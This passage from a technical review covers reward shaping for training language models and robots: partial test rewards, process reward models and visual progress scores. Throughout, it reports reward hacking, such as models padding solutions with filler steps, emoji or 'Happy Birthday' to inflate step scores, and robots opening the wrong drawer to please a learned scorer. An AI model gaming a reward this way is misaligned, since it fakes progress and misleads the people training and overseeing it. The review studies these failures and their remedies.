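All of these methods add a progress signal to some test of the finished task. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of replacing the full test with a partial one. They trained models on competitive programming problems, where a solution has to be both correct and fast. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a set length, and 0 otherwise. The limit ranged from 100 characters to a million, and one version used every test. A length limit allows a partly successful program to earn the full reward, though it doesn't give graded credit for each test passed. For example, a simple program that tries every possibility can pass the small tests but run out of time on the large ones.

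The easier tests gave more frequent reward but barely changed the success rate, which suggests that more frequent reward is not enough to improve learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the easier tests, which had a limit of 1,000 characters, solved 61.7% of problems on a separate benchmark that used all the tests. When trained with the full tests, it solved 61.6%. These are averages over three runs, which differed very little.

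The mix of failures changed a great deal. On hard problems, the model trained with the 1,000-character limit exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts and gave wrong answers or crashed in 37.5%. Training on all the tests reduced the first figure to 8.7% but raised the second to 49.0%. The stricter reward pushed the model towards clever, efficient algorithms, which it often got wrong. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave the model tools or a full coding environment, and when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the trade-off appeared even on problems of medium difficulty, so it seems to occur wherever problems approach the limit of a model's ability.

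Some of the slow programs might also have been wrong, so the researchers reran them with 100 times as much time. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, depending on the training setup. A language model judged most of the rest. The trade-off looked much the same after this correction.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Training on an older problem set with more tests per problem led to time and memory failures in 28.9% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% for a newer set with fewer tests. The older tests rarely used large inputs. A progress score that counts passed tests has the same weakness. If a task has nine small tests and one large one, a slow program scores 0.9, even though passing the last test may require a completely different algorithm.

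A full terminal reward would rank a fast, correct program above a slow one, but it makes no difference when every program in the group fails. In that case, the slow program would probably get a higher partial score than an efficient one with a small bug, and training would push the model towards brute force. This makes partial test scores riskier than the alarm checks, where each switch the agent turns off brings it closer to finishing.

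### Evidence on speed and hacking

Most of these experiments measured final performance, so there is less evidence that checked progress also makes learning faster. In AppWorld, success on the training tasks rose at about the same rate with GRPO, with final progress added, and with turn-level credit, but results on new tasks differed. After six hours on four GPUs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 70.4% of a separate development set with turn-level credit, compared with 64.6% with added progress and 62.0% with GRPO. The 70.4% and 64.6% figures match those from late in training, so they reflect better final performance more than faster early learning.

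Hu and colleagues found that progress rewards cut the computing time for each update by nearly half. Their software replaces groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, and such groups are rarer when failed attempts can earn different scores. This saves time even if the model learns no more from each update than before. In the Lean experiments, the combined reward raised the proof success rate faster and further during training than the whole-proof reward did. It also added almost no computation, because the program had to check every proof anyway.

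Researchers paid much less attention to hacking. Zheng and colleagues measured it directly by counting programs that exceeded the time or memory limits. Kim and Yun found that proofs stayed about the same length, which is evidence against padding but not against other tricks. Hu and colleagues tested the scorer with 14 cheating attempts before training began. Ma and colleagues didn't measure hacking, but their agents' success rate went up, which could hardly have happened if the agents had abandoned the task for easy progress.

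A smaller distortion could be harder to see. Early in training, in AppWorld groups with both successes and failures, failed attempts by agents trained with progress rewards completed more of the task than failed attempts by agents trained with GRPO. The agents trained with progress rewards may have come closer to succeeding, or they may have learned to pass the easy checks and leave the hard one. Recording which checks the failed attempts passed, and whether the same one kept failing as progress rose, would help distinguish these explanations.

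## What happens when the shaping signal is a model that scores reasoning steps?

Few reasoning tasks have checks like the alarm settings or Lean's error reports. To reward the steps of an ordinary mathematical solution, designers usually train a process reward model, which reads the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often from 0 to 1.

The scoring model learns from examples of right and wrong steps. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people labelled every step by hand, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as right if enough attempts reach the correct answer. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

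Process reward models are good at picking the best of many finished solutions, but training a policy on their scores is a harder test.

### Why longer solutions earn more

Suppose a solution earns 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of its step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used these weights. Consider three solutions to the same problem:

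- A is correct and has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It earns 8.5.
- B is the same solution with six sentences restating the problem after the first step, each scoring 0.95. It earns 14.2.
- C restates the problem ten times at 0.95 each, then gives a wrong answer in a step that scores 0.2. It earns 9.7.

C earns more than A despite being wrong, and B earns the most despite containing no more mathematics than A. The individual scores are reasonable, since restating a problem is not an error. The problem is that the scores are added up, so as long as they are positive, every extra step increases the reward, just as every forward step did for the agent that walked in circles.

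Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In one solution, the first steps were phrases such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later steps consisted of a single emoji or the word "nothing". These scored 0.1 to 0.2, but even a low score added to the total, which reached 146.42. No step can earn more than 1, so the solution must have had well over a hundred steps. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. When step scores were added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

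Two common remedies for excessive length, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, were not reliable. With either one, an artificially padded solution could still rank above the original.

### Capping scores and paying differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

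A good step then earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so padding can't raise the total.

The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. In a solution with K steps, step K − 1 keeps its full score and the last step gets no step reward, because the answer check already covers it. The sum is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K−2₎ − s₍K−1₎) + s₍K−1₎ = s₁

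The scores after the first cancel, as potentials do, so the total depends only on the first step's score and whether the answer is correct. The table shows both repairs applied to the three solutions, with η = 0.85.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 8.5 | 4.95 | 5.9 |
| B, correct and padded | 14.2 | 4.95 | 5.9 |
| C, padded and wrong | 9.7 | −0.65 | 0.95 |

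Delta is anchored because a failure earns at most 1 and a success at least 5. Clip has no such guarantee because its penalties can add up. A correct solution with twenty steps that each score 0.55 would earn 5 − 20 × 0.3 = −1, which is less than a single wrong step scoring 0.2.

However, Delta can still reward filler steps, even though the total doesn't show it. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, except that the last step gets only the reward for the answer. When the model could finish, adding one more filler step therefore earns slightly more credit than finishing. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because a filler step's score can then be at most zero.

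When the small model always chose its most likely next token, it scored 31.4% with Clip and Delta together, compared with 30.6% when rewarded only for correct answers. When it sampled its answers instead, the figures were 28.2% and 27.1%. The combination also helped the five other models tested, of up to 7 billion parameters, with one exception on one measure. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added only about one percentage point.

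### Judging a solution by its weakest step

One wrong step can invalidate a whole solution, so people who use process reward models to choose between finished solutions often compare their lowest-scoring steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought this rule into training with a method called PURE. If w is the worst step in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

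min(sₜ, …, sₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The worst step's score counts against every step up to and including it, and later steps get no credit. Adding a step can never raise the lowest step score. If a correct answer earns 5, solutions A and B would both earn 5.8 and C would earn 0.2.

In one training example, an attempt had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every solution step a negative return, which would teach the model to plan and never solve anything. PURE gave every step a negative return, with the lowest at the first wrong step.

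In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score/T), with T = 0.1, so that low scores count most. The approximation brings back a little of the length problem. Solution A's weighted total is 0.85 and B's is 0.89, because the padding takes some weight away from the weakest step. But this total can't exceed the highest single score, however long the solution is.

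Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K, then trained three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In the mixed version, only a tenth of the problems had an answer check. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
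| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, with some answer checks | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as runs with answer checks alone in about 30% as many updates. The mixed version's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. It scored 82.5% there, while the other two versions scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, its average lead was about 0.6 points.

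The researchers also reported each run's best saved checkpoint, which doesn't show what happened later. With step scores only, PURE began to hack the reward around update 270. The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the scorer gave these replies high scores. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. Summing the scores was far worse, and training collapsed by update 25 even with the answer checks included.

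PURE stayed stable with answer checks on only a tenth of the problems, although the rest had no such anchor. Stability also depended on the weight given to the step scores. When the researchers doubled that weight, a run collapsed at update 365, after long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear.

The scorer had beaten the best published result on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that such tests use fixed solutions and so do not measure how a scorer behaves when something optimises solutions against it.

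### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

A step can be correct without being useful. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score a step by how much it changes the probability of reaching the right answer:

step reward = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Restating the problem earns about zero because each step is rewarded for the change in the chance of success, and restating doesn't change it. If the probabilities are exact, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and a whole solution earns 1 or 0 for its answer minus the initial chance of success. Extra steps therefore can't change how attempts at the same problem rank.

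The probability has to be defined for a particular solver that takes over after the step. If that solver is the policy being trained, the step reward adds nothing, because ordinary policy gradients already credit each step with the change in this probability. Setlur and colleagues use a separate solver, which they call the prover. One possible prover runs the original policy K times and succeeds if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

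Suppose a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step earns 0.42, about twice what it would earn with the original policy. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.97 to almost 1, and the step earns 0.03. A prover that is too strong can complete nearly any solution correctly, so it barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover doesn't distinguish them either, because it fails whatever the step was.

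A strong prover does more harm if the designer rewards its chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. A step that only restates the problem then earns almost 1, because the prover is likely to solve the problem anyway. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

Using changes as the reward to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters raised accuracy by 11 and 15 points over the starting policies. Final accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with training on outcomes alone. The smaller model also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The best prover for both was a 2-billion-parameter model that the policies overtook within a few updates, so the method doesn't just copy a stronger solver.

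These gains are much larger than those from Clip and Delta, but the two studies used different models, scorers and baselines, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from measuring progress instead of correctness.

### Letting the answer checker decide

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores only where the answer check has nothing to offer. For each problem, the policy makes eight attempts, and a program checks the answers:

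1. If some attempts are right and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
2. If every attempt is right, the group provides no signal, as usual.
3. If every attempt is wrong, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in that attempt. The program subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

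Unlike gates that give step rewards only after a success, this method uses the scores when attempts fail. It also limits the harm from bad scores, because a policy that learns to exploit the scorer gets no reward for doing so in any group with both a success and a failure.

The models trained on MATH problems. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of them. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 39.9%. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six benchmarks after training.

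| Training method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer checks | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6 | not run |
| Product of step scores instead of answer checks | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| The same product, but only in all-fail groups | 26.7 | not run |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | not run |
| VeriGate without later scores in each step's credit | 25.3 | not run |
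| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The gate matters more than how credit is assigned. It raised even the crude product of step scores from 10.0% to 26.7%, within about a point of the full method. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for VeriGate, but these figures average the relative gain on each benchmark. On AIME, the larger model went from solving two of 30 problems to three, a 50% gain by this measure. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6, and the lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2.

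The step scores were most useful on problems that ordinary GRPO couldn't learn from. The researchers selected 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model still failed on every attempt after one pass, and trained only on those. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate.

On these hard problems, training on the product raised the scorer's average score to 0.51, but a second process reward model gave the same solutions an average of only 0.03. With VeriGate, the two averages were 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap suggests that the policy trained with VeriGate exploited the scorer less. However, both policies solved under 2% of the problems, so the claim that VeriGate improved the reasoning itself depends on the second model's scores.

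When every attempt in a group fails, VeriGate's sums also favour longer attempts again. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps and another has ten, and every step scores 0.5. The opening step of the short attempt gets a sum of 1.5 and an advantage of −0.57. The opening step of the long one gets a sum of 5 and an advantage of +1.80, although it is no better. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group equally changes nothing, but extra steps raise some sums more than others. Averaging the scores instead of summing them would remove the reward for length in this example.

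### How DeepSeek's objections have held up

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained mainly on answer checks, lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek reports that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that models label them unreliably, and that human labelling doesn't scale. It also reports that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It adds that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

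Later work supports the worry about defining steps. VeriGate starts a new step at every blank line. When Cheng and colleagues compared attempts by their average reward per step, the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, leaving no separate steps to score.

Labelling reasoning steps is also still difficult. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on automatic pseudo-labels was very poor at finding the first mistake in a solution. The best scorer overall had also learned from a large amount of step-by-step supervision. *Cliff* (2026) uses a stronger teacher model, rather than a trained scorer, to mark the first mistake in a failed attempt. The teacher must first solve the problem itself, and if it fails, training falls back to ordinary GRPO. This is a sensible safeguard, but a developer training the strongest available model has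 no stronger teacher to use.

Models have also continued to hack process rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for matching human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique, and its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

"Inevitably" still seems too strong when an answer checker constrains the scores. VeriGate and the mixed version of PURE both outperformed training on answer checks alone, and neither collapsed at its normal settings. But their policies had at most 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek trained models of up to 671 billion, and neither result shows that the gains would justify the cost at that scale.

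### When a right answer comes from bad reasoning

The answer check rewards a lucky guess as much as a valid derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that guess an answer to a science problem and then verify it instead of deriving it. It conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because guessing sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. No controlled training experiment has tested this conjecture yet.

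Ordinary GRPO makes this worse by reinforcing every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong ones, as *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Step scores could correct this by giving invalid steps lower scores. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that step labels often reveal errors that the final answer hides.

Many process reward models get their labels from final answers. Gao and colleagues marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step will be marked correct 57% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to check whether the step itself is sound, even when the solution later reaches the right answer.

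Several of the methods above would not catch a lucky guess. VeriGate does not use step scores when a group contains a success, and *Cliff* checks for mistakes only in failed attempts. Setlur and colleagues reward progress towards the answer, arguing that a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find it. Under their method, a guess that happens to be right counts as a great deal of progress.

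To discourage lucky guesses, a designer has to apply step scores to successful attempts as well. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus half the score of the weakest step. A sound solution whose weakest step scores 0.9 earns 1.45, and a lucky guess whose weakest step scores 0.1 earns 1.05. A careful attempt whose weakest step scores 0.9 but which reaches the length limit before giving an answer earns 0.45. Sound solutions now rank above lucky guesses, and every success still ranks above every failure.

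Some designers would want the careful failure to outrank the lucky guess. With these scores, that requires a weight above 1.25 instead of 0.5, and that weight would also let a bad solution with inflated scores outrank a genuine success. Even the smaller weight works only if the scorer gives good reasoning high scores. Agrawal and colleagues found that many correct solutions to the hard problems in DAPO-MATH received low scores, so a penalty meant for lucky guesses would also fall on valid work.

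## Do bounded visual progress rewards keep robots on the task?

Robot tasks, like written reasoning, often lack exact checks. In a simulator, a program can read a drawer's position, but in a real kitchen it often has only camera images. Designers therefore use models that estimate from the images and the instruction how much of the task the robot has done, usually as a number from 0 to 1.

### From camera images to a progress score

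*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys progress reward models. Some use only the current image. This is fast, but the image can be ambiguous, since a gripper holding a cup just above a table may be picking it up or putting it down. Others use a series of images. The goal can be given as a sentence, a picture of the finished task or a video of someone doing it.

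The simplest methods need no training. One measures how closely an image matches the instruction. Another prompts an existing vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. A score of 0.6 from such a model doesn't necessarily mean that the task is 60% done, so designers usually have to rescale it. Other models are trained on videos of successful attempts, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion.

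A designer then has to combine the score with a success signal. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into K stages, numbered from 0. One model identifies the current stage k, and another estimates the progress p within it. The reward at each step is 1 if the robot has succeeded and (k + p)/K otherwise, so a robot halfway through the third of four stages earns 0.625. These rewards add up over an attempt. If attempts end at success, a robot that waits at 0.9 for ten steps collects 9, compared with 1 for finishing at once.

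### Scoring failures by their distance from successes

Scoring each attempt only once avoids that problem. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, do this for vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Every success scores 1. The program scores a failure in four steps:

1. V-JEPA 2, a model trained on large amounts of video, converts the video of each attempt into a list of numbers.
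2. The program groups similar successes and finds the centre of each group, since a robot can often do a task in several ways.
3. It measures the distance from the failure to the nearest centre and compares it with the average distance for all failures.
4. A sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, with closer failures scoring higher, and the program multiplies it by 0.8.

A failure at the average distance scores 0.4, and one a standard deviation closer scores about 0.58. No failure can reach 0.8, so every success scores at least 0.2 higher than any failure. The score depends on the other failures' distances, so it doesn't measure the share of the task completed.

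On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the starting model was trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded 48.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.2%, with 59 to 219 updates per task group. SimpleVLA-RL, a separate system that used the same kinds of input but rewarded only success, reached 96.9%. In a direct comparison, learning was also faster with the progress score than with GRPO using success alone, especially on long tasks.

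Fei and colleagues tried five weights for the progress score. A weight of 0.8 did best, followed by 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. At a weight of 1, successes still score highest, but a failure can score almost as much. We can learn little from these results about which failures the score encourages, because at 99.2% success there are few failures to examine.

### Following a single demonstration

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure progress against one successful demonstration. They first train a model on ordinary videos to distinguish clips from the same part of a video from other clips, including clips played backwards. During reinforcement learning, the program compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration. If the best match is 70% of the way through, the progress estimate is 0.7.

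The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is confident and lies further along than any earlier confident match. The program sets the confidence threshold by checking how well the demonstration's clips match one another. Going back and forth earns nothing extra, unlike on the simulated bicycle. However, every advance earns the same reward, whatever its size. A robot that jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 earns 1, while one that gets there in five smaller advances earns 5.

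In simulation, the researchers multiply this reward by a weight, add 5 for success and subtract 0.5 per step. Whether every success outscores every failure therefore depends on the weight and on the number of clips in the demonstration.

They also trained a real two-armed robot. The table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded before training and after 90 training attempts. Robometer is a general-purpose model that scores robot videos.

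| Task | Before | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding the shirt, which the robot almost never completed by chance. Robometer did worse than the success reward alone on the container-passing task, so a bounded progress score can also slow learning.

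The confidence threshold seems to matter a great deal. In one pair of shirt-folding videos, the failed attempt earned half as much progress reward as the successful one with the threshold, and about 1.89 times as much without it.

RARM also worked when the demonstration showed an object with a different shape and colour, which helps a designer who has no video of the exact object. But a model that is insensitive to an object's appearance might also fail to detect that the robot has picked up the wrong one.

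### Rewarding steps that led to success before

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use the robot's own past attempts as the guide. The reward for each step is

success + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

Success is the usual terminal reward of 1 or 0. w⁺ is the share of past successes in which the robot took the same action in the same state at the same step, and w⁻ is the same share for past failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. If the robot took that action in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is about 1.1. If it never did so in a success, the logarithm is clipped to −β.

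Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success rate, for any positive λ and β. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof compares two situations with n steps left:

- If the robot can no longer succeed in time, none of its remaining steps can have occurred in a past success. Each gets −λβ, for a total of −nλβ.
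- If the robot can still succeed, each step on a successful path gets at least −λβ, and success adds 1. The total is at least 1 − nλβ.

Keeping success possible is therefore always worth at least 1 more than making it impossible. Applied backwards from the last step, this means that every reward-maximising attempt succeeds whenever success is possible. The argument fails if outcomes are partly random, because a route with more shaping reward might have a lower chance of success.

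The theorem covers only the best policies, and a failed attempt can still score higher than a successful one. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and an attempt lasts ten steps. A robot that follows a familiar route for eight steps, each worth +1, and then makes a fatal mistake scores 8 − 2 = 6. A robot that takes an entirely new route and succeeds at the last step scores −10 + 1 = −9. New solutions therefore start at a disadvantage, although the best familiar route still succeeds.

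Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a classifier estimates the ratio. On a real robot arm, the method reached over 80% success on three tasks, while training on success alone made no progress on two of them. It helped π₀, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, reach 90% success on simulated tasks in about half as many steps. On two simpler tasks where training began with 200 demonstrations, the method did about as well as an older imitation method that doesn't use the success signal.

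### How robots learned to open the wrong drawer

In all these methods, a simulator or a person provided the success signal. Luo, Xu and colleagues' *CRITICHACK* (October 2026) tested what happens when a learned score replaces that signal. The result is the strongest evidence so far against relying on a bounded visual reward.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer out by more than a further 20 millimetres. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%.

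Three sets of training runs used different rewards, each bounded between 0 and 1. The first used Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on eight frames and the instruction. The second used RoboReward-8B's grades for each attempt, rescaled from a 1 to 5 scale. The third used true completion, calculated as the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1.

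The researchers also tested some of the policies on a real robot without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table. The simulation columns show changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
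| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not run | not run |

All five simulated Robometer runs and three further runs increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between Robometer and true completion (95% interval about 4 to 25).

A designer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked. Checking Robometer's overall accuracy before training would have given little warning. It scored a random success from the starting policy above a random failure from the same policy about 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, which mostly scored low.

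Luo and colleagues then rescored stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero. Robometer could recognise the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

### An outcome grows when it beats its competition

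The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also applies here. It multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), so when β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored well above the overall average and became more common.

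A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. The other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its type, the best policies would be:

| KL weight β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Wrong-drawer failures increase even though successes score higher. Lowering the bound wouldn't change which scores higher. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so it only slows the change.

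If wrong-drawer attempts get the highest scores, strong optimisation can also reduce success. Luo and colleagues saw this in a smaller experiment, where GRPO learned to choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the robot. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A second run gave nearly the same result.

The researchers also used the rule to make correct predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position, so the researchers predicted that a nearly identical red decoy would cause trouble only when it was in that position.

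With the decoy in the second position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Swapping the cubes reduced them from 18% to zero. They also fell to zero when training kept the decoy in the second position but sometimes coloured it blue, as predicted. Robometer's score for a blue decoy depended more on which cube the robot had stacked, and the policy learned a single position preference from both colours. The same reward model could therefore help or harm on the same task, depending on the layout and the decoys.

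### When the success detector makes the same mistake

Robometer recommends a training recipe that includes a kind of terminal signal. Each step earns −1 plus the model's progress estimate. When the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, the attempt ends and the penalties stop. If the success estimate were accurate, this would reward the robot for finishing the task quickly.

Luo and colleagues checked the detector on 4,464 recorded drawer attempts:

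| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports success | 73.4% | 89.4% | 1.6% |
| Average step at which the attempt would end, out of 300 | 295 | 236 | 297 |

The detector accepted more wrong-drawer failures than successes, and sooner. If the progress estimate were 0.5 throughout, ending 59 steps earlier would save the robot about 30 points. Three training runs with this recipe raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. The detector failed as an anchor because it used the same model and images as the progress score and made the same mistake.

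A learned detector can avoid this failure. A small task-specific classifier was trained on 384 attempts with correct labels from the simulator. In a version of the task with a different starting policy, training on this classifier's output alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable.

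A true success reward with a shaping weight below 1 ranks every success above every failure, but wrong-drawer failures might still become more common at first. If the reward were 1 for success plus λ times Robometer's score, wrong-drawer failures in the original task would average 0.61λ, and all attempts together would average 0.172 + 0.32λ. By the same rule, wrong-drawer failures would initially increase if λ were above about 0.59, because their average reward would exceed the overall average. As successes became more common, the overall average would rise and wrong-drawer failures would start to decrease. This is a calculation from the starting scores, not a training result, but it supports using a small shaping weight when success is rare.

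### A check before training, and a repair

The rule suggests a cheap check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its predictions were right in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. A person can label the videos if there is no simulator. But the designer has to know which wrong outcome to look for, and the check can't detect behaviour that appears only during training.

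When the check fails, the reward needs to change, because weaker optimisation only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns to the eight moments that Robometer would score. It moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, re-renders the images and has Robometer score those instead. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it, because the new images show that drawer closed.

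The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes barely changed, at 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, which matches true completion. In the stacking layout that had caused trouble, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training.

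Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore earlier states and a reliable list of the objects named in the instruction. It could also mislead the reward model when a task requires first moving an object that isn't named. If the robot had to push a box aside to reach the drawer, the new images would show the box back in the way.
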